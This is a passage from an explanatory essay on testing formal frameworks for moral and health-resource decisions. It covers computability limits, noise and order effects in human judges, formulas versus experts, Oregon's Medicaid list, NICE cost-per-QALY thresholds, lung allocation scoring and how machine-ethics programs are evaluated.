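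Zame's result is a better example of an ethical question that a widely used set of axioms leaves open. People had already asked, for moral reasons, whether a complete ranking can treat all generations equally and respect Pareto.

### Undecidable facts and the cost of computing

Some verdicts depend on facts that no general method can establish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. Suppose the ministry permits software for dialysis machines only if it will never stop running. Every program either stops or doesn't, so the rule gives a verdict on each one, but no procedure can find every verdict.

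The ministry could instead require each developer to supply a proof that the software will keep running, and check the proof with a proof assistant. It would reject some safe programs whose developers had no proof, but it could always reach a decision. A time limit also helps, because anyone can check whether a program stops within a million steps on a given input by running it for that many steps.

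Other problems are solvable in principle but could take too long. Suppose 60 programmes have different costs, and the ministry wants to find the best combination that fits its budget. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 1.15 billion billion, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need more than 36 years to check them all. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem. It is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Finding the best set of kidney swaps is also NP-hard if each swap can involve up to three patient–donor pairs.

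This is much less serious than undecidability. Some methods solve many realistic knapsack problems exactly, and others quickly find a combination guaranteed to be within 1% of the best total. The ministry would only need to publish the size of the possible error. Kolker and colleagues' planning program has no such guarantee for large problems.

### Theories that assume unlimited computation

Some formal theories are impossible to calculate even for a tiny world. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) formally defines the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as much as possible. Oesterheld models the world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules, and then has to work out which patterns in the grid have preferences, whereas economists usually start with a list of people and their utility functions.

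For each pattern s and possible utility function u, Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(u | s) measures how far a utility function u counts as the goal of a pattern s. It depends on P(s | u), the chance that someone trying to maximise u would have chosen s, and on P(u), which is higher for simpler goals. Most things in the world increase disorder, so the fact that a pattern does so is little evidence that disorder is its goal. The pattern's welfare is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by P(u | s). Adding up the welfare of every pattern at every time gives the value of the world's history.

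These sums are infinite, and their values can depend on the order of the terms. Oesterheld suggests adding up the differences between two histories instead, and accepts that some pairs may remain incomparable. The formula also uses a measure of simplicity that no program can compute, so Oesterheld calls it incomputable "in theory and practice". This makes the formula hard to check against intuitions. For example, nobody can calculate whether trivial patterns with trivial preferences dominate the total.

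MetaEthical.AI is a project to specify an ethical goal for AI in computer code. It assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the human brains in it. According to *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, the code first looks for the decision procedure that best explains each brain's behaviour. It then works out what the person would value by combining the values of many possible future versions of them, giving more weight to versions that better meet the person's own standards for making decisions.

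A commenter expected to find steps in the code that nobody knows how to carry out. The project's author replied that the only uncomputable part is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and that a finite approximation could replace it. The rest might still take "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. Code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one, so only about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, had automated tests.

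An approximation would make the theory easier to apply but could create new gaps in its rankings. Two equally reasonable approximations of complexity might give different values for the same brain and so rank two policies in opposite orders. Officials would then have to choose one approximation or accept only the rankings on which both agree.

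## Comparing the framework with unaided moral judgement

Making a framework complete does not necessarily make its answers better than an official's unaided judgement. Nobody can look up whether the ministry should have funded A or B, so any comparison of the two has to rely on other signs of good reasoning.

### Measures that need no answer key

Suppose half the officials use the framework and half use only their own judgement. Both groups should start from the raw applications, since two officials who start from a finished table of healthy years will agree simply because they can both add. The ministry could then measure four things:

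| Measure | Test | How a bad framework could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict twice | Give an official the same application again a month later | "Fund whichever programme helps the fewest people" never changes its answer |
| Agreement between users | Give several officials the same application separately | Officials who share a prejudice will agree |
| Indifference to wording and order | Change the description but not the facts | A rule that looks only at cost ignores the wording, and also ignores the patients |
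| Acceptance after reflection | Explain the verdict and the objections to it, then ask whether officials accept it | People who benefit from a rule, or grew up with it, may accept it however long they think |

Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* distinguishes a noisy system, in which judges give vastly different sentences for the same crime, from a biased one, in which they consistently punish certain crimes too harshly. Checks based on repetition, agreement and rewording can detect noise, but not a bias that everyone shares.

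Bad results on these measures are therefore more informative than good ones. If each application has one right answer and two officials give opposite verdicts on 30% of applications, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 15%. If they always agree, their error rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

Agreement also depends on whom the ministry asks. For *Withholding and withdrawing life-sustaining treatment*, Rydvall and Lynöe (2008) sent the same case of a severely ill patient to Swedish doctors and members of the public. Among those who replied, 82.3% of the doctors and 40.2% of the public would withhold treatment. Two of these doctors picked at random would agree about 71% of the time, and a randomly picked doctor and member of the public about 44%.

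Testing whether moral judgements are indifferent to irrelevant changes requires first deciding which changes are irrelevant, and that can be a moral question. *Physician Decision-Making Patterns and Family Presence* describes a survey of 454 Japanese physicians, who were less willing to treat a patient without family than one with family. In one scenario, the odds that they would use artificial ventilation were a quarter as high for the patient without family. Someone who thinks every patient has an equal claim to treatment will call this a bias, but someone who thinks relatives' interests count may not. Changing the order of two cases in a questionnaire is a safer test, because hardly anyone thinks the order matters morally.

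### Order and wording effects in philosophers

Ordinary people's moral judgements change with the order and wording of the cases they judge. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a reply called the expertise defence, that results from untrained people are weak evidence about trained philosophers. According to Tobia et al., this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less affected by irrelevant factors.

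In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. They designed a second experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), to give expertise the best chance of showing a benefit. It compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

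Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem. One was Switch, the side-track case, and the other was either Push, a version of the footbridge case, or Drop, which replaces the push with a lever and a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so its average rating moved from slightly good to slightly bad. Push changed less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

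*Order effects in moral judgment*, a paper from 2012, argued that order affects judgements only of acts that people normally find acceptable, and only when those acts come immediately after an unacceptable one. The large shift in Switch fits that pattern, but the smaller shifts in Push and Drop suggest it is not a strict rule.

Philosophers were about as susceptible to order effects as everyone else. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave both acts the same rating when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that specialising in ethics reduces the effect.

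Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to consider other versions and descriptions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases.

The same experiment tested whether wording affected people's choices, using a scenario about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. A second scenario, about a nuclear accident, had the same structure. In whichever scenario they saw first, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as people saved, and 79% did when they were described as deaths. The figures for non-philosophers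 were 43% and 83%.

A framework that ranks programmes by expected survivors scores both disease programmes at 200 under either description. One that penalises risk ranks the certain programme higher under both descriptions. In each case, the framework's treatment of risk doesn't depend on how the programmes are worded, though this doesn't show that the treatment is right.

One defence of the participants is that they may have read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200 and "600 people will die" as at least 600, which would make it rational to answer the two versions differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect in the second scenario people saw, but answers there shifted towards those given under the opposite wording.

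The evidence that order also changes philosophers' principles is weaker. In the 2012 experiment, order affected whether they endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Endorsement was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. In the 2015 experiment, it was 59% when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, a difference that could easily be chance. A ministry may therefore do better to ask officials about general principles as well as cases, although philosophers' views on one principle, whether face-to-face harm is worse, did vary with whether they had read Push or Drop.

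### Different judges, identical cases

Courts are a good place to look for disagreement between professionals, because judges are trained and experienced and know that their decisions matter. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes a 1974 sentencing experiment in which 50 federal judges in the north-eastern United States received five case files a week for six weeks. Twenty of the files were real cases, chosen to represent the judges' normal work, with the identifying details changed.

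In one case, the sentences ran from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Twelve judges gave at least 15 years, and twelve gave eight years or less. In another case, about stolen securities, one judge imposed three years in prison and another a year's probation. The judges were unanimous about whether to imprison the defendant in only four of the 20 cases. In 12 of the other 16, at least six judges took each side, so at least six were wrong in each of those cases if it had a right answer.

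The judges worked from paper and knew that nobody would serve these sentences, so they may have taken less care than usual. But they all read the same report, whereas in court different probation officers might describe similar defendants differently. Partridge and Eldridge conclude that the experiment approximated real sentencing reasonably well. Experience on the federal bench did not seem to reduce the disagreement.

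Almost every judge was severe in some cases and lenient in others. *How noisy is your company*, from strategy+business, distinguishes level noise, which is variation in people's average severity, from pattern noise, which is variation in how they respond to particular cases, and occasion noise, which is one person's variation from day to day. The courts could have corrected level noise by subtracting a year or two from the harsh judges' sentences, but this would have achieved little because most of the disagreement wasn't level noise. Since no judge sentenced the same defendant twice, the experiment can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise.

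More recent figures cover many more defendants than the 1974 experiment but are harder to interpret. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compared 873 judges who sentenced 301,326 defendants between 2016 and 2020. In half of the 159 courthouses, the judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more. Differences between the cases may explain some of that variation, but they cannot explain the variation in the 1974 experiment.

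People can also agree about what matters and still reach different verdicts. Cook, Guyatt and colleagues (1995) found that intensive care staff consistently named certain facts about a patient as important in deciding whether to withdraw life support, but their decisions varied greatly. The staff's own values may explain part of this variation. A shared list of considerations would not have removed it, because the staff would still have had to weigh the considerations against each other.

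### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book on the subject. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the two methods. The clinical method combines information by informal thought and sometimes discussion, and the mechanical method by a fixed procedure such as an equation.

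Dawes (1979) argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even crude equations predict well. To build one, a researcher puts the factors on a common scale, gives each a plus or minus sign according to whether it should raise or lower the prediction, and adds them. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

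| What people predicted | Human judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students there | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
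| Teachers' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges in all four rows and beat fitted weights in three, because a formula fitted to a small sample picks up chance patterns in that sample. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per factor before they do better than equal ones. The 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee comes from only 23 students, so it is less reliable than the other figures.

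Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's example of predicting a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. In another group, where couples rated their happiness only after keeping count, the correlation between the score and the ratings was 0.81, compared with 0.40 in an earlier group. Dawes suggests that the counting may have influenced the ratings, and one woman decided to divorce after seeing her totals. A ministry's score could influence its officials in the same way, so they should write down their own judgements before they see it.

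Dawes wrote that every study since Meehl's book supported formulas over clinical judgement. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a later meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found more modest support. Across studies of health and behaviour, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but they did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Even a formula that only matches an expert may be worth using, since it is usually cheaper and anyone can check it.

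### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

The second column of figures in Dawes's table comes from a method called bootstrapping. Researchers fit a formula to a judge's predictions, without looking at the outcomes, then use the formula instead of the judge. Surprisingly, the formula can predict better than the judge it copies, and simple arithmetic explains why.

Suppose a formula explains 64% of the variance in an official's predictions, and the other 36% comes from things unrelated to the outcome, such as tiredness and the order of the files. The official's correlation with the outcome is then √0.64, or 0.8, times the formula's. If the formula's correlation is 0.5, the official's is 0.4. The formula predicts better because it follows the official's policy without the unrelated variation.

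That variation might contain real insight as well as noise. In this example, the official would beat the formula only if the unexplained part of their predictions correlated with the outcome at more than about 0.17. In most of the studies Dawes reviewed, the judges' insight wasn't enough to beat the formulas. The one published exception he knew of was a study of loan officers who predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time on average, and their models 72%. A reanalysis that rescaled the financial data reversed this result for most of the officers, and simply comparing each firm's assets with its liabilities gave the right answer 80% of the time.

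In Dawes's table, random weights with the correct signs did about as well as the judges' weights or better, so the models did not do better because the judges had chosen especially good weights. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which factors to look at and knowing which direction they point, but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. These ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the doctors had recorded did.

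### What carries over to ethics

All these studies compare predictions with something that researchers can check later, such as a grade, a diagnosis or a death. Part of the ministry's work is also to predict a fact, namely how many healthy years C will add. The evidence supports using a formula for that estimate if the ministry can identify the relevant factors.

The evidence also supports applying weights consistently once the ministry has chosen them. An official who means to give equal weight to equal needs, but gives less to the last application of the day, is making a mistake by their own standard. The survey participants who changed their minds about kidney patients between sessions may have been inconsistent in the same way. Bootstrapping could help an official find the policy behind their past decisions, but it would keep any prejudice in that policy. If an official adds four healthy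 years to half the applications from their home town, a model fitted to those decisions will add about two years to every application from that town.

The studies provide no evidence about which moral weights are right. Dawes does recommend equal weights even for some goals that nobody can measure, such as a graduate student's long-term professional fulfilment, because different sets of weights usually give similar results. If two factors X and Y are on the same scale and uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. But Dawes notes that the results are similar only when the factors are not negatively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.8, the two sums are uncorrelated.

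Moral considerations often conflict in this way. Total benefit and the patients' need have a correlation of −1 across the three programmes, because C has the largest total benefit and the best-off patients, while B has the smallest total benefit and the worst-off patients. If the ministry puts both factors on a common scale and weights them equally, the programmes tie. Weighting benefit at 51% and need at 49% ranks them C, A, B, and swapping the weights reverses the order. So the ministry can't avoid a moral argument about the weights by making them equal.

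A dispute over police bullets in Denver shows how to separate questions of value from questions of fact. In 1974 the police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets and called ballistics experts. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then had the experts rate each bullet on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each criterion should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the old one and less risk of injury than either the old bullet or the one the police had proposed, and the city council accepted it.

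Preferring a bullet that is both safer and more effective than the old one requires no careful weighing. But for eight of the bullets, no single rival was better on both effectiveness and harm, so choosing among those eight depended on the weights. Everyone's acceptance shows that equal weights were a workable compromise, but not that they were morally correct.

### The case for judgement

The strongest objection to fixed weights comes from particularism, the view that good moral judgement does not depend on general principles. If Jonathan Dancy is right that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another, an official who always applies the same weights will get some kinds of case wrong every time. Variation in unaided judgements that looks like noise may then be a sensible response to differences between cases.

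The formula studies don't rule out this objection. Dawes claims that experts do no better than formulas when both use the same recorded information, but an official can also notice something that nobody thought to record. Suppose both patients in B have refused the treatment. If the form has no box for refusal, the programme still scores 40 healthy years, but anyone who reads the letters in the file will see the problem. Adding a box would deal with refusals, but not with other facts that nobody anticipated.

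Particularism does much less to explain why people reach different verdicts on identical cases. Someone who responds to the details of a case should respond the same way whenever those details are the same. The details of Switch did not change when it came after Push, and the judges who gave three years and 20 years had read the same file. A particularist can say that one of those judges saw the case correctly, but the ministry would still need a way to find out which.

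A framework can use what officials notice without letting them overrule it whenever they like. It can flag a case for review if the scores are very close, if an official reports a feature that the form leaves out, or if the official's own verdict, recorded in advance, differs greatly from the score.

Flags should lead to a second opinion rather than an automatic exception. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 applications have an unlisted feature that should change the decision, and the framework is right about the rest. Officials notice 18 of the 20, but also wrongly see a decisive feature in 10% of the other 980. If they could overrule the framework on their own, they would make 98 bad exceptions and miss two good ones, for a total of 100 mistakes, compared with 20 if they always followed the framework. If a second official independently reviews each flag and is right 90% of the time, about ten bad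 exceptions get through and about four good ones are missed, so the total falls to about 14.

The reviewers also need to examine applications other than the flagged one. Dawes warns that a university that admits someone with a low score because of a special talent automatically rejects someone with a higher score, who may have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Before the ministry takes money from B because B's patients refused treatment, it should find out whether the patients in A and C want treatment.

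## Testing the framework on real decisions

The sentencing and diagnosis studies gave people files that researchers had prepared. A working ministry has to decide with late data, a fixed budget and patients waiting for an answer. A framework performs well under those conditions if:

- officials can use it with the information and time they have,
- they can explain its results to the people affected,
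- it serves the aims its designers stated, and
- somebody notices its failures and corrects them.

Under Holly Smith's usability demand, a framework must be usable with limited information and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that how to meet this demand depends on whether success means only making the right decision or also carrying it out. A ministry has to carry out its decisions, since a ranking it can't legally or financially put into effect is of no use.

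When a result looks wrong, the cause may be an incorrect fact (such as a treatment's success rate), a wrong weight, or something the framework leaves out. Officials need to know which, because adjusting a weight to offset a bad estimate distorts every other result that uses that weight.

### Oregon's first list

In 1987 a seven-year-old boy, Coby Howard, died in Oregon after the state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, had stopped covering the bone marrow transplant he needed. *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) describes how the case led to a statewide plan. John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, argued that thousands of poor Oregonians lacked even basic care. The plan was to insure more of them and control the cost by covering fewer services. A commission would rank the services, and the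 legislature would decide how far down the list to fund.

The commission calculated its first ranking, in 1990, in four steps:

1. Interviewers telephoned 1,001 people and asked them to rate six limits on daily functioning and 23 symptoms, from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health).
2. Panels of clinicians estimated the chance of each outcome with and without treatment.
3. The expected improvement, multiplied by how long it would last, gave the benefit.
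4. The cost divided by the benefit gave each treatment's position, with the cheapest benefits at the top.

The scale came from earlier research in California. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a 1992 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, shows how it works. Someone with a bad cough loses 0.257 from a perfect score of 1, another 0.077 for spending most of the day in bed, and 0.061 for being unable to work or do their other main activity. That leaves a weight of 0.605. A $3,160 treatment with an 80% chance of curing the person for ten years would gain, on average, 0.8 × 0.395 × 10, or 3.16 healthy years, at a cost of $1,000 per healthy year.

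*Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) reports that the list ranked surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill, at about the same level as caps for damaged teeth. The list also ranked treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions.

Accounts differ on who rejected the list. *Priority setting in health care* attributes its withdrawal to public outcry. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan, report in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (2007) that the list conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner. The commission never sent it to the legislature.

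### Sorting out Oregon's errors

A tooth cap can rank above a life-saving operation when treatments are compared by cost per healthy year. The California scale subtracts 0.170 for a group of problems that includes toothache, missing teeth, a runny nose and trouble hearing. Suppose a $50 cap removes such a problem for five years, and a $5,000 appendix operation saves 40 healthy years. The cap gains 0.85 healthy years at about $59 per year, compared with $125 per year for the operation. For the price of one operation, the state could buy 100 caps and gain 85 healthy years instead of 40.

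Anyone who thinks this is absurd can blame the facts, the weight or an omission, and Oregon's critics blamed all three.

There is good evidence of factual errors. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The 1990 list, which was supposed to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness, had almost no rank correlation with those estimates (−0.08). The 1991 list, which largely ignored cost, had a correlation of 0.39. The published estimates also contained errors, but a list built on good data should have matched them more closely.

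Some of the commission's data were unavoidably weak, because it found so few studies of outcomes that it had to rely on clinicians' experience for most treatments. It also gave each treatment a single average benefit, but *The Oregon Plan* (Haas and Hall, 1992) points out that the benefit of a heart bypass varies with the patient's age, risk factors and extent of disease. A list that ranks all bypasses above all hip replacements can't answer the useful question of how many of each to pay for.

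The weights were also doubtful. The dental example gave the tooth problem a weight of 0.170, but the operation would rank above the cap if that weight were below 0.08, and people seem to exaggerate minor complaints on such scales. Baron and Ubel cite a study in which people rated life with a small, nearly painless cyst on the hand at 92 out of 100, where 0 was as bad as death. Taken literally, that rating implies that sparing 13 people the cyst would do more good than saving one person's life.

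The physician David Hadorn argued that better numbers would not have helped, because cost-effectiveness omits the "rule of rescue", people's wish to give priority to anyone whose life is in danger. Others replied that different weights could include it. For example, someone may rate a condition halfway between death and good health but still prefer saving 25 lives to curing 100 people of it. Counting each cure as at most a quarter of a saved life would reproduce that preference. So whether Oregon left something out or weighted it wrongly depends partly on how one writes the formula.

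The people who objected could also have been wrong. Baron and Ubel asked 70 volunteers to rate 16 treatments, taking price into account, and then showed them a ranking based on their own ratings. Forty-seven wanted to change it, and they tended to move expensive treatments up. They had considered cost when rating the treatments but paid less attention to it when looking at the list. The tendency was weak, with an average correlation of 0.11, but it means that discomfort with a ranking doesn't prove the ranking is wrong.

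### What Oregon changed

The commission dropped the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories. It ranked treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery first, maternity care second, and treatments that bring little or no improvement last. Within each category, it ordered treatments by effectiveness and cost. The commissioners then moved individual treatments "by hand" wherever the result still looked wrong.

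In August 1992 the federal government rejected the plan. Its lawyers feared that the telephone survey had introduced prejudice against people with disabilities, so the commission had to remove the survey's answers. DiPrete and Coffman say the commissioners did not think their method was biased, but wanted the plan approved. Without the answers, the commissioners relied more on their own judgement. The objection was reasonable, because outsiders' ratings differed from patients' ratings, but the remedy replaced published weights, which anyone could criticise, with opinions that were harder to check.

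The commission returned to a formula in 2006:

score = category weight × (sum of impact scores) × effectiveness × need for treatment

The category weights run from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for inconsequential care. The impact scores cover healthy years lost, suffering, effects on other people, the vulnerability of those affected and the prevention of complications. A treatment's score is its category weight multiplied by its total impact, effectiveness and need scores. An appendix operation with a category weight of 40, a total impact of 11, and the maximum scores of 5 for effectiveness and 1 for need would score 2,200. A tooth cap with a category weight of 20, a total impact of 4, and the same effectiveness and need would score 400. Counting cost had helped produce the rankings that embarrassed Oregon, and the state fixed them partly by using cost only to break ties. The operation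 would therefore score 2,200 even if it cost a million dollars.

According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), the commissioners moved fewer than 5% of lines by hand under this formula, compared with more than 70% under the earlier method. The new formula matches their judgement much better, but this doesn't show that patients are healthier, because the commissioners both designed the formula and decided when to override it.

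Oregon's stated aim was to cut services instead of dropping people from coverage when money ran short, and it only partly succeeded. About 1.5 million people had gained coverage by 2007. But the services above the funding line cost about 90% as much as the whole list, so moving the line would save little, and the federal government was reluctant to let the state move it. The state cut eligibility and payments to doctors instead. After it introduced new charges in 2003, enrolment in the programme's expansion fell from 104,000 to 49,000. The ranking worked for comparing treatments, but it didn't cover the decisions that hurt people most, which were about premiums and eligibility.

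Oregon funds 470 of the list's 641 lines, and the cutoff has not moved since 2012, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project*. The federal government has told the state to stop using the list for its main purpose, deciding coverage by a treatment's rank, by 1 January 2027. The Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026) proposes keeping the list as guidance on which treatments are medically necessary. Oregon will then cover more conditions, including fibromyalgia and tension headaches, and a recent estimate is that its payments to health plans will rise by only 0.7%.

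### NICE and the price of a healthy year

NICE uses the kind of ratio that Oregon abandoned, but it compares one treatment at a time with the care that patients already get. It therefore never has to publish a list that puts tooth caps beside appendicitis. Its main figure is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra quality-adjusted life years:

(cost of new treatment − cost of current care) / (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current care)

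Suppose patients on current care live for four years at a weight of 0.5, which makes 2 QALYs, and their care costs £10,000. With a new drug they live for five years at 0.6, which makes 3 QALYs, and their care costs £40,000. The drug adds one QALY for £30,000. (NICE would also discount later costs and benefits by 3.5% a year.)

For about two decades, NICE usually accepted treatments that cost less than £20,000 per QALY and wanted stronger reasons as the figure approached £30,000. In December 2025 the British government announced that the range would rise to £25,000–£35,000 in 2026, as part of a medicines deal with the United States. The drug in the example would then be in the middle of the range instead of at the top.

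Since 2022 NICE has also given extra weight to severe conditions. It judges severity by comparing the QALYs patients can expect under current care with those they could expect without the condition.

| QALYs lost to the condition | Share of expected QALYs lost | Weight on each QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Under 85% | 1 |
| 12 to under 18 | 85% to under 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

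If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. Suppose the patients in the example would have had 16 QALYs without their illness. Under current care they have 2, so they lose 14 QALYs, or 87.5%. This gives a weight of 1.2, which lowers the drug's cost to £25,000 per weighted QALY. Because the weights rise in steps, a small difference in QALYs lost can greatly change how much the health service would pay. At a threshold of £35,000, it would pay up to £42,000 per QALY for patients who lose 17.9 QALYs and up to £59,500 for patients who lose 18.

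Trials often end while many patients are still alive, so someone has to estimate how long they will live, and NICE's results are sensitive to errors in those estimates. If patients on the new drug live for four and a half years instead of five, at the same total cost, the drug gains only 0.7 QALYs and costs about £43,000 per QALY.

The threshold also depends partly on facts, because it should reflect what the same money would achieve elsewhere in the health service. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the service gained one QALY for about every £13,000 of extra spending. If the estimate is right, spending £30,000 on the new drug gains one QALY while other patients lose about 2.3, which would be a reason to lower the threshold.

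Changing the weights can matter just as much. NICE's new health weights raised the cost per QALY of treatments that don't lengthen life by an average of 59%. A rise of that size would take a treatment from £20,000 to £31,800 per QALY, with no change in its price or in what it does for patients.

The standard calculation also leaves things out, such as a patient's return to work. NICE's committees can consider some omitted benefits when they discuss a treatment. Companies and patient groups can appeal against a decision, but the patients who lose when money goes elsewhere rarely know they are affected and so can't appeal.

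### Points for donor lungs

Since March 2023, the national transplant network in the United States has decided who is offered a donor's lungs by giving every patient a score out of 100 for each available donor. Before that, it first considered patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, so a very sick patient just outside that limit could lose the lungs to a healthier one just inside it.

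| Goal | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Preventing death on the waiting list | 25 |
| Long-term survival after the transplant | 25 |
| Access for children | 20 |
| Access for people who once donated an organ | 5 |
| Access for patients who are hard to match by blood type, immune system or height | 15 |
| Efficient travel and placement | 10 |

To set these weights, the network asked patients, clinicians and members of the public to compare the goals in pairs, using the analytic hierarchy process. Its committee then simulated how different weights would change who got lungs, and chose the final weights itself.

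One plainly moral change was to weight urgency and survival after the transplant equally, where the previous score gave urgency twice the weight. Suppose Ann earns 80% of the points for urgency and 40% of those for survival, while Bob earns 50% and 80%. With 25 points for each goal, Bob leads by 32.5 to 30. If the same 50 points were divided two to one in favour of urgency, Ann would lead by 33.3 to 30.

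After the change, patients received transplants at a higher rate and fewer died waiting. But the number of donors was also rising, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new score.

Patients with type O blood can receive lungs only from type O donors, but those lungs can also go to patients with other blood types. The original scale gave type O patients too few points to make up for this competition, and their access to transplants fell. The network found the problem and raised their points within the first year.

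This was an error of fact, because the designers had misjudged how the points would affect access. The remedy was to change the points, but that doesn't make it an error of weight, since nobody had changed their mind about how much equal access should matter. If the public instead decided that 20 points for children was too many, that would be a dispute about weights. The score also omits patients whose doctors never referred them, because it compares only people who are already on the waiting list. No change in points can fix that omission.

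### How machine ethics tests its programs

Researchers in machine ethics build moral principles into software and robots, usually with no real decisions to learn from. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field and found no standard way to evaluate this work. Many researchers invent their own criteria. Of the surveyed papers that program principles in directly, nearly half had no evaluation, and some contained only a worked example.

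Some researchers stage a scene and watch what the machine does. In one experiment, a small wheeled robot had to stop another robot, which stood in for a person, from reaching a virtual hole. The researchers then added a second "person", so the robot had to try to protect both. These experiments can reveal practical failures, such as reacting too slowly, but only in the scenes researchers thought to stage.

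Others use model checking, which examines every possible run of a simplified model of the program. Researchers used it to prove that a similar robot would choose an action it expected to end with the person in the hole only if it expected every other action to end the same way. The proof covers how the robot chooses, but not whether its predictions are correct. If the robot wrongly expected the person to fall no matter what it did, it could choose any action and still satisfy the rule.

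A few studies measure error rates or computing time, as Kolker and colleagues did for their planning program. In another study, researchers generated 1,000 pairs of models, with one model in each pair representing a person's preferences and the other a set of ethical principles, and measured how far the preferences had to yield to the principles.

Researchers usually test programs that learn from examples by giving them a list of questions with expected answers. The best-known of these programs, Delphi, learned from a large collection of people's moral judgements and agreed with human judges at a high rate. But users found they could change its answers by rewording a question. Critics objected that people's opinions about right and wrong don't determine what is right, and that moral questions shouldn't be treated as a test to pass.

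A high score on such a list proves little, partly because the list may contain few hard cases. The ETHICS dataset, a widely used benchmark, deliberately includes only cases with a clear answer. Suppose a program gets every easy case right and every hard case wrong. It would score 100% on a list of easy cases and 95% on a list with one hard case in 20, but if 30% of a ministry's applications were hard, it would get only 70% of the ministry's applications right. Any sensible list would include "treat pneumonia before removing warts", but a formula could get that right and still rank tooth caps beside appendix operations.

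The expected answers can also be wrong, even for held-back cases, and a program can give the right answers for bad reasons. An older program, Truth-Teller, compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and listed the reasons that applied to each. Professional ethicists rated its comparisons alongside ones written by students, and it did moderately well. This test is more informative than a list of yes-or-no answers because it checks whether a program identifies what matters in a case.

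Shared test environments would at least let researchers compare methods on the same problem. Zhong and colleagues describe one that simulates a neighbourhood dividing up its electricity, where a program has to account for fairness as well as comfort. But a program that did well there would still need to be tested on the decisions it was meant to make.

### A trial protocol

A ministry could test its own framework in four steps.

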